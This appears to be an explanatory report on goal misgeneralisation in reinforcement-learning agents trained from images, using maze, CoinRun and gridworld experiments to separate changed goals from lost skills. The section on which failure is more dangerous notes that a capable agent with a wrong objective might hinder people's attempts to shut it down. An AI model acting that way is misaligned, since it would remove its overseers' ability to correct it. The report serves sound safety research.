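# Changed goals and lost skills in reinforcement-learned agents when visual features shift

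## Agents that learn from images and two ways they fail

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Its designers set the reward to be high when the agent does what they want. A training algorithm repeats this over millions of steps, adjusting the agent to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Often the observation is an image, and the agent must learn from reward alone which parts of it matter.

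Agents that learn from images can perform almost perfectly in their training environment but badly in one that differs only in appearance or layout. Researchers call such a difference between training and testing a distribution shift. Under this shift, some agents stop functioning and get stuck or wander. Others keep all their skills but go somewhere the designers never intended. Both failures can earn the same low score, and most research on generalisation used not to distinguish between them.

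### A mouse, a maze and a yellow line

A simple maze experiment illustrates the basic ideas. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to steer a mouse through a maze to a yellow diagonal line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later used the same code and describe the set-up in detail. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and a program varies their layout, the position of the line and the background texture throughout training. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. Each episode is one attempt at one maze, and it ends when the mouse reaches the line or after 500 steps. Reaching the line earns a reward of 10, the only reward available.

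The agent receives the maze as a 64 by 64 pixel image, stored as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A pure yellow pixel has 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue. An agent could find the line by combining the red and green grids, but on many backgrounds it could also do so using only one of them.

A convolutional network turns these grids into a move. Its basic part is a filter, a small block of numbers that slides across the whole image and responds strongly wherever the patch underneath matches it. Because the same filter passes over every position, it can detect a short diagonal streak in any corner of the maze. Later layers combine earlier responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives a probability for each move. Training sets the numbers in the filters, without anyone specifying that the network should detect lines or yellow.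 In this report, a visual feature is any property of the image, such as a colour, shape or texture, that the network learns to detect and act on.

During training the agent has two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that looks at the same image and estimates how much reward is still to come. The maze experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of moves that turned out worse. It also removes the incentive to change a move's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value (a fifth, say) in one round of updates, because bigger changes often ruin the policy.

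Suppose the critic estimates at some junction that the mouse will collect 6, and the mouse goes on to collect 10. PPO then raises the probability of the turn the mouse took there. The actor and critic may share much of one network, as Schulman and colleagues allow, but after training only the actor controls the mouse. The critic can therefore be wrong about a new maze without affecting where the mouse goes.

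### Levels that a program writes

The maze comes from Procgen, a set of games that researchers at OpenAI built to test whether agents learn skills or memorise levels. For years, researchers had usually tested agents in the environments they trained in, which could not show which they had done. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, so that they could hold some back for testing. Their agents overfitted, doing worse on new levels than on the training levels, even when the training set was surprisingly large.

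A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to sixteen games. The generator sets each level's layout, the images used for objects and backgrounds, and where objects are placed. In the original Maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents in every game had to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they could cope with unseen ones, and some games required as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In a variant with a fixed sequence of levels, agents became competent on the first several, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game.

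A new Procgen level is a mild test, though, because it comes from the same generator as the training levels and uses the same images and placement rules. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator itself. A mouse trained on thousands of mazes can solve another one, but however many yellow-line mazes it trains on, "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" produce the same behaviour, because the line is the yellow thing in all of them. This is an example of underspecification, where several policies solve the training task equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

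### Changing the target, its place or the scene

Changes to a maze can affect the target's appearance, its location, or only the scene around it. Each kind of change challenges the agent in a different way.

Langosco and colleagues replaced the target, a yellow line, with a red line and a yellow gem, each in a random place. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. This is weaker evidence of a preference for the gem than it seems, because the agent often couldn't see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels erased line objects in about half of the levels they sampled, but gems in only a fifth. They rebuilt the maze at a fixed 5×5 size with every object visible and trained 100 agents, most of which still went to the gem. When they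 swapped the red line for a blue one, however, some of the agents became much less competent at reaching anything, so changing the line's colour can change the goal of some agents and reduce the skill of others.

Moving the target is a shift only if it stayed in one place during training. The yellow line appeared in different places throughout the mouse's training, so moving it again is not a shift. If the designers had always put the line in the top right corner, "go to the top right corner" would have earned exactly as much reward as "go to the line", and only placing the line elsewhere would show which of the two the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with cheese always in that corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Similarly, an agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end still went to that end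 when the coin was moved.

The remaining kind of change leaves the target alone and alters its surroundings, such as the floor, walls or lighting. The task is the same and a human player would hardly notice, but the numbers that reach the network can change considerably. For example, a black floor is 0 in all three grids, so a pure yellow line on it stands out in the red and green grids but vanishes in the blue one, where the line is also 0. On a mid-grey floor, which is about 128 in each grid, the same line is bright in red and green and appears in blue as a dark streak. A policy that had learned on grey floors to follow the dark streak would lose the line on a black floor, although the line's pixels had not changed. This example is based only on arithmetic; Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained separate agents for their black and grey floors and did not move an agent from one to the other. A change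 of floor within the range seen in training does not count as a shift, which is one reason to randomise textures.

### The wrong goal and the lost skill

The intended goal is what the reward was supposed to make the agent pursue, which here is reaching the line. An agent's behavioural objective is the goal that best explains what it does. For the mouse that walks briskly to the yellow gem in the test maze, that objective is something like "reach the yellow object". Yellowness was a proxy for the intended goal because following it led to the line in every training maze. In the test, it led to the gem instead. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent under distribution shift still acts competently but towards something other than the intended goal. A mouse that jams itself into a corner or shuffles back and forth shows capability failure, because it no longer acts competently towards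 any goal.

In the first case, the reward was not at fault. The agent received it only for reaching the yellow line. But the reward did not specify which property of the line mattered, so whether the agent misgeneralised depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted it to reach yellow objects, an agent that goes to the yellow gem has generalised correctly. Langosco and colleagues and Ramanauskas and Şimşek both state that going to the gem is misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to reach the line.

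Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show a cleaner contrast in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered past obstacles as skilfully as before, kept following the bot, and got a large negative score. Its competence made the result worse than random movement, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

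The two failures also need different remedies. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that predicts the reward for those outcomes. Better predictions of outcomes should make the agent more competent in new environments. But if its reward model is biased, they also make it reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

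We can divide the mouse's behaviour into three jobs. Target detection is finding the candidate objects in the image, target choice is selecting one of them, and movement skill is getting to it. The mouse that heads for the gem does the first and last of these well, and only its choice differs from what the designers intended. A mouse that cannot pick out a blue line against the floor may roam aimlessly, as if it had forgotten how to walk a maze, yet the same mouse might go straight to a yellow line. Its behaviour with the blue line alone is still a capability failure, but we cannot tell from that label which job went wrong.

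Experiments can partly separate detection, choice and movement. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put their agents in 8×8 mazes with two objects and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The first count measures choice. The second includes both failures to detect the objects and failures to move to them, and separating those takes further tests.

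This does not imply that the network contains three corresponding parts. Some agents are partly divided in this way. Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, which has one learned model for how the world changes and another for reward. The maze agents were not designed with any such division. In a single network, a filter that responds to yellow on the left could feed almost directly into "move left", with no selection stage in between. Partly for this reason, Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, and their definition does not require a goal stored inside the model. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far single networks of this type plan towards goals that they represent internally.

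### How the terms arose

Vlad Mikulik drew this distinction before the experiments, in a two-page note called *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019). The note grew out of his work with Evan Hubinger and others on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a longer report on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions serving some objective. The report covers the danger that this objective might not be the one the designers trained for. *2-D Robustness* proposes two axes for robustness, capabilities and alignment, in place of a single measure of how well a system keeps working in new situations. A mouse that finds the red line is high on both. The mouse at the gem is high on capabilities and low on alignment. The mouse in the corner is low on capabilities, so its alignment makes little difference.

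On this picture, more robustness is not always an improvement. Mikulik thought that with some systems one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He also conceded that the axes had no obvious measure. In the discussion below *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked why there should be two axes at all if behaviour does not divide uniquely into a goal and the skill of pursuing it. The mouse in the corner, for example, could be very good at pursuing a goal of sitting in corners. The reply was that researchers usually have more than the behaviour to go on, because they can retrain the system a little, or vary the test, and see whether the skill comes back. That seems right for mazes, where the test is easy to vary.

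The terminology took a few years to settle. Hubinger used "objective robustness" in 2020, and Langosco, Koch and their co-authors wrote of "objective robustness failures" when they first released their experiments in 2021. Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralisation", which Langosco and colleagues adopted in the 2022 version, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and partly so that the field would not have two names for the same thing. They also separated the term from mesa-optimisation, since an agent can misgeneralise its goal without running any internal search. The term has kept that meaning, including in Brown and Young's work. They add a broader term, goal generalisation, for what an agent will pursue in a new environment given everything it trained on before, whether or not its designers intended it.

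## How to tell a changed goal from a lost skill

A low score is not enough to tell whether an agent's goal has changed or it has lost a skill, so researchers have proposed several other measurements. Each depends on an assumption about what competent behaviour looks like, and some agents fail in ways that do not fit those assumptions.

### Comparing goal-seekers with devices

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on a method from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). The method draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or as if it had beliefs and desires. A mechanical explanation works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is much simpler than a description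 of all its weights.

Orseau and colleagues made the comparison numerical by calculating how probable a system's trajectory, the record of what it observed and did, would be under each kind of explanation. One explanation is that the system is an agent, which they define more narrowly than is usual in reinforcement learning, as a goal-seeker that mostly makes the best moves towards some target. The other is that it is a device, a fixed rule for reacting to its immediate surroundings. In their small grid worlds, a device registers only its own last move and the type of square ahead of it, and it has a set response to each combination, such as turning right at a wall.

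An observer does not know in advance which target or which rule to try, so the calculation averages over all the candidates:

P(τ | goal-seeker) = Σ_R P(τ | R) × η(R)

P(τ | device) = Σ_d P(τ | d) × η(d)

Here τ is the trajectory, R is a possible reward function and d is a possible device. The weight η is how plausible a candidate was before anyone saw the trajectory. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the test setting is low and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable for goal-seekers than for devices. The calculation also ranks the possible goals, because those that make the trajectory most probable gain the most weight.

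To find P(τ | R), the method assumes that a goal-seeker makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and then averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has T moves, exactly one of the four possible moves is best at each step, and the system fails to make the best move k times. The average is then

P(τ | R) = (1/3)^k × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. Ten moves straight to the target have a probability of 1/11. With one wrong move among the ten, the probability drops to 1/330, so a single detour makes that target a thirty times weaker explanation. Devices get similar treatment. A device explains a path well if the same surroundings keep leading to the same move.

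Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20×20 grid. They let the target be any accessible square and generated four kinds of trajectory by rule, without training any networks. In the training case, the path runs from a random start to a target that never moves. In the goal misgeneralisation case, the target has moved but the path still takes the shortest route to its old position. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised one route from one starting square. If it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it meets the memorised route, it follows that route to the end. The robust policy takes the shortest path to the target, wherever the target is. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

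| Trajectory | Goal-seekers | Devices | Reported probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues, whose method this is, use natural logarithms and start by treating goal-seekers and devices as equally likely. For the capability failure that gives

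P(goal-seeker | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)) = 1 / (1 + 20.1) ≈ 0.047

which is lower than the reported 0.0674. To get 0.0674, the two entries would have to differ by about 2.63 instead of 3. Rounding is enough to explain this. An entry of 72 could stand for anything from 71.5 to 72.5, and 69 for anything from 68.5 to 69.5, so the true difference could be as small as 2 or as large as 4, and the probability could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.119. Averaging may also contribute. If the entries are averages over many trajectories, the average of the individual probabilities will usually differ from the probability calculated from the average entries, and Langosco and colleagues do not explain how they averaged. The trajectory counts as a device in any case.

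The device explanation fits the random moves only slightly better than the goal-seeker explanation, and not because a fixed rule predicts them well. Guessing at random among four moves scores ln 4, or about 1.39, per move, which comes to 69.3 over 50 moves. The device explanation does about as well as this, and the goal-seeker explanation does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 random moves, where devices scored 141.64 and goal-seekers 144.11. A low probability in the last column means that a goal explains the path poorly, but other explanations may be no better.

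The comparison also cannot tell the misgeneralising policy from the robust one, because both are clearly goal-seekers. Only the test reward separates them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trained agents do not always follow paths as simple as these four trajectories. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the agent starts towards a magenta balloon and then turns away to a green one. Goal-seekers that can switch targets explain this path very well (30.3), but goal-seekers that must keep one target explain it worse than devices do (92.1 against 64.5). Langosco and colleagues did not allow for switching in their gridworld, so on their test a mouse that sets off for a red line and then turns to a yellow gem could look like a device, even if it walks to both competently.

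A lost skill can also be mistaken for a changed goal. Because every accessible square is a candidate target, a mouse that walks straight into a corner and stays there may count as a competent seeker of that corner. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes the related point that Orseau and colleagues' definition has trouble in simple settings with only a few possible behaviours. For a thermostat, for example, "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so neither description has much of an advantage.

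The answer also depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. If the devices register only the square ahead, they cannot represent "go to row 3, column 18", so a path to a fixed position looks purposeful. If any computer program could be a device, some devices would contain a planner and a target, so the device explanation could never be much worse than the goal explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition "relative" in the paper's subtitle.

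Scale is the most practical obstacle. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose sensible weights over possible goals and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For their image-trained agents, they instead watched the behaviour and proposed an objective that would explain it, treating the existence of a plausible objective as sufficient. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead proposes measuring the extent to which a system optimises a goal, which may be easier to scale up to neural networks.

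### Whether the agent could still reach the intended goal

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. By their definition, such an agent has misgeneralised its goal if its behaviour there achieves some other goal instead. If the agent could not have achieved the intended goal, they count the case as a capability failure. The definition does not require a reward function or a list of devices, so it applies to any learning system, including language models.

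The mouse that goes to the yellow gem can be classified differently under the two definitions. In a level where shrinking the image has erased the red line, the mouse may still walk efficiently to the gem. It is then pursuing a goal but earning a low reward, which fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. But no mouse can steer towards a line missing from its image. At best, it could search the maze until it came across the line. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would probably be a capability failure. I think that classification is more useful, because making the line visible might be all the mouse needs.

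It is hard to decide what an agent is capable of. Shah and colleagues propose that a model is capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with how long it would take to learn from scratch. For a maze agent, this would mean rewarding it for reaching red lines and measuring how soon it reaches them reliably. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each of their simplified maze agents for 10 million steps. If one of them learned to go to red lines after 100,000 more, most people would agree that it already knew how to get through a maze and only needed a new target. If it took 9 million, they would suspect that it was learning the task from scratch. There is no obvious cutoff between these, and Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional. Tuning may also teach the agent the skill it is meant to test for.

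In practice, they chose their examples by simpler standards. The agent had to keep abilities that anyone could see, and it had to score nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. The word "non-trivial" presumably rules out a mouse that only sits in a corner.

Even then, some agents fall between the two goals. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which there were almost always monsters around. When the researchers let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected apples, but it collected fewer apples and more shields than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues place its goal midway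 between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". The agent trained on longer episodes serves as a control because it shows how many apples a competent agent could have collected.

### Measuring preference and competence separately

A less formal method is to measure preference and competence separately, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek do in their scatter plots of preference against episode length. They measured preference by putting two objects in each maze and counting how often an agent reached one before the other. They measured competence by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. To check how often an agent would step on an object by accident, they made one object invisible. The agent walked over it about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

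This avoids any calculation over possible goals, but it can detect only preferences between the objects that the researchers included. A mouse that walked competently to the top right corner and stayed there would have very long episodes, so in the plot it would look like a mouse that had lost its skill. A single number for competence can also hide differences between levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention agents that are fully capable in more than half of the levels and stuck in the others, which could give a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this happen.

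Researchers who already suspect a particular proxy can measure it directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for instance, reports how well agents score on the proxy goal when it conflicts with the intended one, and how well they perform on levels where the two agree.

A reader commenting on Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* proposed measuring an agent's competence without relying on people's judgement of what it is doing. Researchers would apply inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, to the agent's behaviour in the test setting. They would then train a new agent on the inferred reward until it scores as well as the original, and count the training steps. More steps would indicate that the original agent was more skilled.

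This works well for the mouse in the corner. Even if the inferred reward is "be in the corner", a new agent could quickly learn to sit there, so the original would get little credit for it. But the count depends on the form of the inferred reward as well as on the skill. A reward for every step towards the gem and a reward only for reaching it can both explain the same path, and a new agent will usually learn faster from the first. The reader also considered training the new agent to copy the old one's moves, but was unsure how to tell when the copy had become equally competent. The larger difficulty is that inferring a goal from behaviour requires some idea of the agent's competence, which is what the researchers were trying to measure.

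### The same behaviour fits many goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a policy as p(R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns the reward into a policy. They prove that knowing exactly what a policy would do in every possible situation doesn't rule out any reward function, because for each one we can choose a planner that produces this policy whatever reward it receives. They wrote about inferring what humans want, but their mathematics applies to any policy.

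A natural explanation for why the mouse goes to the yellow gem is that its goal is to reach yellow things and its planner is good. But its goal could also be to reach lines, with a planner that systematically heads for yellow things by mistake. Or its goal could be to avoid yellow things, with a planner that always makes the worst move for that goal. All three explanations predict the same moves in every maze, so testing the mouse in more mazes can't distinguish between them.

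The simplest explanation of an agent's behavior may not identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are always close to the simplest possible. One pairs a planner that always produces the observed policy with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever move the policy makes and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The third gives a reward of -1 for the policy's move and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward. A program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to become any of these. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

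They also argue that a sensible account of human behaviour would be much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify all our particular biases. This argument is qualitative, and it seems weaker for a mouse in a maze, since "go to yellow things by the shortest route" may be about as short as any description of what the mouse does. Even then, it would only match the absurd explanations in length.

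They conclude that an observer has to assume something about what rational behaviour looks like, and that no observation can supply this assumption. The comparison of goal-seekers with devices assumes that a goal-seeker makes the best moves apart from random slips. If a mouse makes the same mistake every time, such as always turning left at a junction where the target is on the right, the method would wrongly count the mistake as evidence about the mouse's goal.

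Another reader of Mikulik's note answered this objection by pointing to retraining. The answer is good because retraining provides evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. The observer knows everything about the policy, but two networks with identical policies could still differ in how quickly they learn to pursue a new target. The answer still assumes that redirecting an existing skill takes less training than building a new one, which seems safe enough for maze agents.

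In some systems, researchers know the goal because they wrote it down. The same reader gave the example of robots that search for a plan that scores well on a hand-written reward function. In a new setting, the search may fail because the problem is too hard. Someone who assumed the search was perfect would infer a different reward from the robot's behaviour, but its designers can check the reward function they wrote and see that the planning failed.

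Theorists can likewise stipulate an agent's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two utility functions that have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge substantially elsewhere. It proves that if all we know about a training process is that it produces some robustly capable agent that does well in training, that agent may pursue the wrong utility function in a new situation. Researchers can't look up a trained mouse's utility function, so they have to infer its goal from experiments.

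### An agent that reaches neither object

Counting failed episodes is not enough to distinguish a changed goal from a lost skill. Suppose a mouse trained on yellow lines enters a maze with a red line and a blue line and reaches neither. It may be unable to navigate this maze, it may fail to detect the lines, or it may detect them and be able to walk to them but not pursue either.

To test whether the mouse can still navigate, researchers can put a yellow line in the same maze, with the same background and starting position. The layout and background should stay the same because a mouse could cope with one maze and get stuck in another. If the mouse walks straight to the yellow line, the maze is not the problem. If it fails to reach even the yellow line, the colours of the new lines cannot be the whole explanation.

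To test whether the network detects the lines, researchers can first check whether the lines are visible in the small image it receives. If they are, researchers can then remove one line, change nothing else, and compare the probabilities the network assigns to each move. If the probabilities change, the line affects the network, perhaps by making the mouse turn away from it. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, since the network might detect the line in its early layers without using that information to choose a move.

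Brief retraining is the best available control for telling whether the mouse fails to detect a line or detects it but does not pursue it. Researchers would reward the mouse for reaching red lines and compare its progress with a new network's, and with its own progress in learning to pursue an object it clearly detects. If it learns to pursue red lines as fast as that object, it could probably detect the lines before retraining. This evidence is not conclusive, because a small adjustment to one filter might be enough for the network to detect a line it previously could not.

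| Control | Cannot navigate the maze | Does not detect the lines | Detects but does not pursue them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line in the same maze | Fails to reach it | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| One line removed | May or may not change its moves | Does not change its moves | May change its moves |
| Brief retraining on red lines | Improves slowly | Usually improves slowly | Improves quickly |

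Agent-2875, one of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach white lines on a black background, shows why the controls matter. It did worse than random movement when both lines in the maze were pure red, green or blue. A general inability to navigate could produce that result, but it is an unlikely explanation here because the same agent strongly preferred purple lines, and it had to reach them to show that preference. Purple combines red and blue, so the network may have failed to detect lines that lacked a signal in both colour channels. The published counts could also fit an agent that detected single-colour lines but had not learned to pursue them.

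A trained agent can do worse than chance here because it has no memory. It reacts only to the current image, so if it walks into a wall and the image does not change, it will probably try the same move again. A mouse moving at random eventually visits most of a 5×5 maze.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses goal misgeneralisation in agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether each is feasible. It points out that an agent must understand its own abilities to judge whether it can reach a target. An agent that underestimates its abilities may ignore a target that it detects and could reach. An observer could easily mistake this for a lack of interest in the target, although the cause is a gap in the agent's competence. Misjudging its abilities can also make an agent favour a target it should have rejected, so fixing this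 fault could reduce both kinds of failure.

Even when the cause of a failure is known, it can still be unclear whether to call it a changed goal or a lost skill. Suppose a mouse detects both lines and could walk to either, but pursues nothing. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it has not misgeneralised its goal, because its behaviour achieves no other goal. Its failure is not a capability failure in their sense either, because it can still reach the lines. It is a capability failure only in the broader sense that the mouse no longer acts competently towards any goal. The controls are more useful than the label for working out how to repair the agent.

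### Which failure is more dangerous

The distinction matters mainly because the two failures can do different kinds of harm. Mikulik remarks that total confusion may be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, because a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder people's attempts to shut it down, which a confused agent could not do. Langosco and colleagues argue similarly that an agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas a capability failure risks only accidents due to incompetence. A reader of Mikulik's note added that larger models might have fewer capability failures but worse alignment failures.

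Ngo and colleagues point out that better planning can worsen the effects of a wrong goal. Suppose an agent's learned reward model selects the wrong target in nine mazes out of ten, and the agent reaches whichever target it selects half of the time. It then reaches the wrong target in 45% of mazes and the right one in 5%. If better predictions of how the maze works let it reach every target it selects, these figures double to 90% and 10%. This is a small improvement if reaching the wrong target is harmless, but if it does damage, the better planner does twice as much.

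Incompetence can still be very dangerous. A self-driving car that loses the ability to steer when the road looks different can kill people without pursuing any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) suggest that failures of roughly this kind may become more typical of advanced AI. They gave language models from 2025 the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers therefore expect AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and think the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

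Their results apply only indirectly to agents trained from images, and consistency is not the same as having a goal. A mouse that jams itself into the same corner on every attempt makes errors that are all bias, though it may not be pursuing anything. Another mouse might reliably set out for the yellow gem but sometimes get lost, in which case it has the wrong goal even though its errors include some variance.

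## When the skill survives and the target is ignored

The clearest early cases of goal misgeneralisation came from moving an object without changing how it looks. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported what they believed were the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 version by Langosco and colleagues added further tests.

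### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past lava, saws and monsters to a coin at the right end. It earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The platforms and obstacles differed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right end. The researchers then tested the agents on new levels, with the coin in a random spot the agent could reach.

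The agents still cleared the obstacles on their way to the end of the level and generally hit the coin only by accident. A CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published behaved the same way, so the result was not specific to one training run.

Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. An agent failed in capability if it died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and failed in goal if it missed the coin and reached the end. Of the two, only a goal failure is good evidence of what the agent was pursuing, because an agent that dies halfway could have been heading for either place.

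Successes can also mislead, because an agent that always runs to the right will collect any coin in its path. The 2022 version therefore includes a baseline with an invisible coin, which the agent can collect only by accident. If an agent misses the visible coin about as often as the invisible one, seeing the coin has little effect on where the agent goes.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show that an agent in *CoinRun* can collect a large share of its coins by accident. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it 55.50% of the time.

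With so many levels, the gap of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Making the coin invisible is a better control for this, because the same trained agent keeps its skill at avoiding lava whether or not it can see the coin. Still, the recorded behaviour also fits their explanation, since in one level the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

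### How few moved coins it takes

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels, then tested them all with randomly placed coins. The higher the percentage, the less often the agents ran past the coin in testing. Even 2% had a large effect. One early reader of the results estimated that it cut goal failures to a third, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in this game.

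This is less surprising than it sounds, because the levels with moved coins are the only ones that reward pursuing the coin more than running right. Even at 2%, training also includes many attempts at these levels. An attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 attempts, of which about 4,000 or more would have a moved coin.

The same reader also noticed that capability failures in the 2021 results became more frequent as more coins were moved. He guessed that a few moved coins are enough to teach the agent to do something more complicated than run right, but not enough to make it good at doing so. Another possibility is that pursuing coins is more dangerous. An agent heading for the end of the level can take the easiest route, but one pursuing a coin on a ledge between two monsters has to go there, so it would die more often even if it had lost no skill.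 Separately trained agents also differ by chance, which could account for a small rise.

In 2021 the researchers counted both kinds of failure on levels with randomly placed coins, so they could not tell whether deaths came from a loss of skill or a harder route. In the 2022 version they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is nearly always at the end. A rise in deaths there could hardly come from awkwardly placed coins, so it would suggest that learning to pursue the coin had made the agent worse at getting through a level.

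### The cheese in the corner

The mouse trained with its cheese always in the top right corner likewise kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. The 2022 version places the cheese at random during training within a region around the corner, and the researchers increased the region's size from 1 (the corner alone) to 16. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with sizes up to 10. Agents trained with small regions stayed biased towards the corner, but they increasingly learned to pursue the cheese wherever it was as the training region was made larger.

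Together with the CoinRun results, this suggests that the number of exceptions in training isn't the only thing that matters. Even in a 2×2 region, the cheese will be off the exact corner far more than 2% of the time, but a mouse that heads for the corner will still come very close to the cheese and may well run into it. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores a coin in the middle of the level misses the whole reward unless the coin happens to be in its path.

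### What the agents needed to see

During training, an agent had to detect saws to survive, but it did not need to detect coins because running right always led to the coin. Its skill at avoiding obstacles could therefore survive when the coin moved, since that skill never depended on pursuing the coin. An object can be in full view and be the only source of reward, yet still be irrelevant to the policy.

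According to Koch and colleagues, this kind of failure requires that training vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills and that it contain a proxy for the intended goal. CoinRun meets both conditions because its generator varies everything the agent must avoid but keeps the coin in a fixed position, which can serve as the proxy.

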